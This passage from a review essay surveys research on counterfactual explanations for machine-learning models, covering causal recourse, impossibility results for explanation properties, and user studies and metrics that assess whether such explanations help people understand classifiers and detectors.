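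Perfect stability isn't desirable either. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) points out that researchers studying climate change and sea turtles may want explanations that respond to small changes in temperature. Similarly, if a slightly larger smudge changes why a detector rejects a sign, the explanation should change too.

### When one change causes another

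A counterfactual can be bad advice even if the model stays fixed and the person carries out the suggested action perfectly. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2020 that people take actions rather than choose new feature values directly, and that the consequences of an action depend on how the features cause one another. The suggested action may therefore not produce the nearest counterfactual.

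Suppose a lender accepts an applicant when 3a + 4b ≥ 10, where a and b are the increases in her income and savings from their current levels. A search that treats the features as independent finds that she can qualify by raising income alone by 3.33 or savings alone by 2.5. If a unit of each is equally hard to achieve, it recommends saving more.

But suppose each extra unit of income also adds 0.5 to her savings. If she raises her income by 2, her savings rise by 1, and her score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Earning more is then the easiest single action, so the search recommended the wrong one. Her new position, (2, 1), is 2.24 from her starting point, so it isn't the nearest counterfactual either.

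The error can also leave her without a loan if raising one feature lowers the other. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who took a better-paid job but did not get the loan, because changing jobs reset her years of employment.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore search over actions:

minimise the cost of the action, subject to S(x after the action) ≥ τ.

To work out x after the action, the method uses a causal model, a set of equations such as b = 0.5a + u, where u stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The method estimates u from her present situation and assumes that u stays the same.

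The equations for a causal model are hard to obtain. Rawal and colleagues could test a causal method only on the German credit data, because they had no causal model for the other two datasets. The method did not protect against retraining, since a causal model predicts how an action will affect the applicant but doesn't account for changes to the lender's model. When the lender retrained a random forest on corrected data, 96% of the method's counterfactuals failed.

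The objection applies only when someone intends to act on the counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020) distinguish using a counterfactual to describe a model's decision boundary from using it to recommend a change. "The detector would have accepted this image at normal brightness" describes the detector, so its truth doesn't depend on what causes overexposure. If true, it remains true of that version after the owner replaces it.

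In practice, an explanation of a monitor's decision can be mistaken for advice about repairs. If a monitor rejects a pump's readings and the smallest edit lowers the temperature, the edit correctly shows what the monitor would accept. But cooling the pump may achieve nothing, because a blocked pipe could be raising both temperature and pressure. An engineer needs to know what caused the readings to choose a repair.

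### Properties that no method can combine

The conflict between three conditions described earlier is one of seven that Amgoud and Cooper prove, starting from a list of nine properties that someone might want from a method. Another of the seven bears directly on stability. No method can have all four of the following properties for every classifier and every input:

- **Success:** it returns at least one explanation.
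- **Non-triviality:** it never returns an empty explanation.
- **Equivalence:** any two inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
- **Novelty:** an explanation contains no feature value that the input already has.

The proof uses only two features, each either 0 or 1. Suppose a detector rejects an input when its two features are equal, so it rejects both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Equivalence requires the two inputs to get the same explanations. Novelty means that an explanation of (0, 0) can't contain a 0 and an explanation of (1, 1) can't contain a 1, so a shared explanation can't contain any value. But success requires the method to return an explanation, and non-triviality forbids an empty one.

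Searching for the nearest counterfactual violates equivalence because the result depends on the input. Returning the same prototype for every rejected input would preserve equivalence, but it can violate novelty, because the prototype may share some values with the input.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove that their list of conflicts is complete. Once we allow for properties that imply one another, each combination that the seven results don't rule out has a method that satisfies it. Such a method may still be useless, since one that never returns an explanation satisfies all nine properties except success.

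## 2021–2026: whether the explanations help people

A counterfactual can be valid, close, sparse and stable and still teach its reader nothing. Checking whether it helps requires an experiment with people, and researchers have run few. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers that proposed 100 methods in total. Only 36 of the papers reported any experiment with people. Of those, 25 tested a specific method and 7 compared it with a rival method. Many of the experiments had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics, and the share of papers with any user study was falling as the field grew.

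### How people correct an image

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make their own counterfactuals, whereas most user studies ask people to judge ones made by a computer. They trained a network on handwritten digits and picked 50 of the 107 test digits it misclassified. For each digit, 42 computer science students saw the wrong label and the right one, then drew or erased pixels to help the network label the image correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes needed. Five other students did the same task, without that instruction, on 30 quick sketches of objects such as bicycles and pizzas.

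Delaney and colleagues ran four searches on the same images: the methods of Wachter and colleagues, of Dhurandhar and colleagues, and of Van Looveren and Klaise, plus REVISE, which edits an autoencoder's representation. On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than the first three searches did. REVISE's edits were larger than people's when measured by the sum of absolute changes, and about the same size when measured by straight-line length. Students who had to keep their changes small made smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of the first three searches.

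People also made different changes from those the searches made. When the network mistook one sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, the students added rotor blades. The searches that found an answer changed a few pixels, with hardly any visible effect.

Delaney and colleagues measured how similar edited images were to prototypes, which were real examples chosen to represent each class well together. They compared how the network's weights would change if it trained on an edited image or on a prototype, and counted the two images as more similar the more alike those changes were. By this measure, people's edits were closer to the prototypes of the right class than the edits from any of the four searches, on both digits and sketches.

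Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of an image before comparing them with the computed ones. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the edits, since changes that differ between people partly cancel. But an average of 42 drawings may look more typical than any single drawing, which could make people's versions seem closer to the prototypes than they were.

The result supports guiding a search towards a prototype, but not the way Van Looveren and Klaise's search does it. Their search returns the smallest successful edit, so it tends to stop near the boundary, whereas people kept editing until the digit looked right. A search meant to imitate people would have to continue past the boundary and make a larger edit.

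It is less clear whether an explanation method should imitate the students' drawings. The students knew what a 5 looks like but not how the network recognises one, so their drawings show how to repair the image, not why the network failed. Delaney and colleagues write that people prefer explanations based on prototypes, but nobody in the experiment chose between explanations or learned anything from one. The drawings are a reasonable model for showing an operator what an acceptable version of a rejected image looks like, but not for helping a developer find a fault in the detector.

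Some evidence also suggests that realism does not help people learn. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer in which people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

The most informative recent experiment gave ordinary counterfactuals a disappointing result. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model. They assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

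- no explanation;
- scores for how much each feature had mattered;
- a single counterfactual, showing changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000;
- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature instead of one value.

In the first 20 rounds, people saw the model's prediction and the explanation, then guessed the true price. The interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale. The single-counterfactual group's errors were smaller by 0.12, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

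The next 20 rounds tested understanding more directly. People saw a new house without the model's prediction and had to guess it. No group did significantly better than any other.

In the last 30 rounds, people chose whether the model or their own guess should count. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the single-counterfactual group did not. When three of the ten features were hidden, the differences disappeared.

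The interval group beat the group with no explanation but did not differ significantly from the other two groups, so Röber and colleagues go too far when they write that their results clearly show the superiority of interval explanations. Relying on the model was mostly sensible in this experiment, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment used one model of fixed accuracy, so it can't show whether the explanations would also have led people to follow a bad model.

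Delaney and colleagues review a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people used a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not help the participants predict the right answer in new cases, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

Other results in that review are mixed. Warren and colleagues studied an app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit, and found that people predicted its judgements better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or none. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people sketch objects for a program to recognise. When the program failed, seeing other people's sketches of the same object improved participants' understanding of the program, but seeing similar sketches of other objects did not. Sketches of the same object resemble a prototype of the correct class, so this result fits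 what Delaney and colleagues' students drew.

People can be satisfied with an explanation that does not improve their understanding. For a model trained by trial and error, *ACTER* (2024) explains failures by showing which earlier actions would have avoided them. It reports that, in a user study on simulated motorway crashes, people rated these counterfactuals as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than the alternative explanations, but the counterfactuals did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures any better.

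Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, explained large errors in sales forecasts by showing which feature values would have led to a reasonable prediction. People who saw the explanations were more likely than a control group to say they understood the errors. They did not trust the model more, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis that includes the experiment. The control group did not answer the questions that tested understanding objectively, so the two groups cannot be compared on that measure.

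### Scores that disagree with each other and with people

Researchers mostly compare methods by formula, which is much cheaper. The trouble is that different formulas favour different methods. Delaney and colleagues scored the edited digits on several measures of realism:

| Source of the edits | Network's confidence | IM1 | Outlier score | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7% |
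| Dhurandhar and colleagues' search | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's search | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | **0.32** | 45.8% |
| People | **0.94** | **0.98** | 0.06 | **50.1%** |

Lower is better for IM1, the reconstruction ratio whose problems were described earlier, and higher is better for the rest. Confidence is the network's average certainty about the right class when some of its neurons are switched off at random. The outlier score uses the Local Outlier Factor. The last column gives a simple classifier's accuracy after training on only the 50 edited digits, as a share of its accuracy after training on 50 prototypes.

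REVISE is the best method by the outlier score and the worst by confidence and IM1. It also made much larger edits than the other three searches, so it would rank last by closeness. A researcher could therefore make REVISE look better or worse than the other methods by choosing the measure.

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) likewise writes that researchers across the field build methods to do well on certain measures and then report that they beat older methods on those measures. Many of the measures conflict, and even very similar methods can recommend changes to different features. He concludes that no single method is best.

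His own remedy is to run several methods and discard any counterfactual that another one beats on every measure. Suppose one counterfactual changes 1 feature and lies 5 units from real data, a second changes 3 features and lies 2 units away, and a third changes 4 features and lies 6 units away. The procedure discards the third because the other two are better on both measures. It then combines the best remaining value on each measure into an ideal, here 1 feature and 2 units, and picks the counterfactual nearest to it. The first is 3 away from the ideal and the second is 2 away, so the procedure picks the second. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting scores, but it only helps if the scores measure something readers care about.

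Liedeker and colleagues compared people's average ratings of counterfactuals from the prototype-guided search with seven automatic scores, including the number of changed features, the size of the edit and the distance to real data. The counterfactuals explained predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The study asked 167 people to rate 85 of these counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each one received about 24 sets of ratings.

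Across the three datasets, only a version of the trust score described earlier was significantly related to overall quality, with a modest correlation of 0.31. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in magnitude. Models trained to predict the ratings from several scores at once did worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating every time.

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It found some, but their directions differed. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity, though I'd treat those directions with care.

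The questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers reversed this scale before computing the correlations. Reversing it would not remove the disagreement between the datasets. People also rated only successful results, and the search had failed on more than half of the inputs in every dataset.

People may not prefer counterfactuals with the fewest changes, as is usually assumed. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one. Keane and colleagues also knew of no experiment showing which distance formula matches what people regard as close. A formula can place a house with 2.312 rooms very close to one with two, for example, even though "2.312 rooms" is meaningless. One set of weights is also unlikely to suit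 everyone, as Barocas and colleagues argued. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which 41 people worked through realistic credit applications, and the results support giving each user a personal set of weights.

None of these formulas measures whether a reader can predict the model's next decision or notice its next mistake. Matching people's ratings more closely would not change that, because a rating records only whether someone likes an explanation.

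### Explanations of rejections

At least one user study of explanations for rejections does exist, and it is older than the work on reject options described earlier. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, explained why a classifier was too uncertain to answer. Like REVISE, their method, CLUE, searches an autoencoder's representation, but it minimises

uncertainty of the decoded input + its distance from the original.

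The classifier rejected roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test inputs. In the main experiment, 40 graduate students in machine learning, split into four groups of ten, answered 18 questions about reoffending and law students' grades. For each question, they saw one rejected case and one accepted case, and had to say whether the classifier would accept a third. The groups differed only in where the accepted case came from.

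| Accepted case shown | Correct overall | Correct when the third case was accepted | Correct when it was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE's counterfactual | **82.2%** | **71.0%** | 96.3% |
| Real case chosen by a person as similar | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Real case chosen at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | **100%** |
| One step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

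Everyone was good at spotting rejections, probably because the third case always resembled the rejected one. Without CLUE, the students mostly answered "rejected" regardless of the correct answer. CLUE's counterfactuals helped them see when a similar case would be accepted. The single-step edits, which resemble adversarial examples, did worse than a random accepted case.

In a smaller test with images, the network's training data contained hardly any sevens with a dash through the stem or fours with a closed top. Five students who saw only labelled examples predicted the network's rejections with 67% accuracy, while five who also saw counterfactuals reached 88%.

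These are large effects, but the groups were small and every participant knew machine learning. Antorán and colleagues tested only whether people could predict a rejection, not whether they could name its cause or decide what to repair.

No comparable study seems to exist for anomaly and out-of-distribution detectors. Pohland and Tomlin tested whether counterfactuals help a language model, rather than people, identify the cause of a rejection. In their 2022 paper on explaining any reject option, Artelt and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether their explanations were useful to humans, and called for a proper user study. Pohland and Tomlin's rejected images would suit such a study well because the cause of each rejection is known. Researchers could ask operators to name the fault with and without a counterfactual, and include some false alarms to see whether the explanation makes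 people trust the detector too readily.
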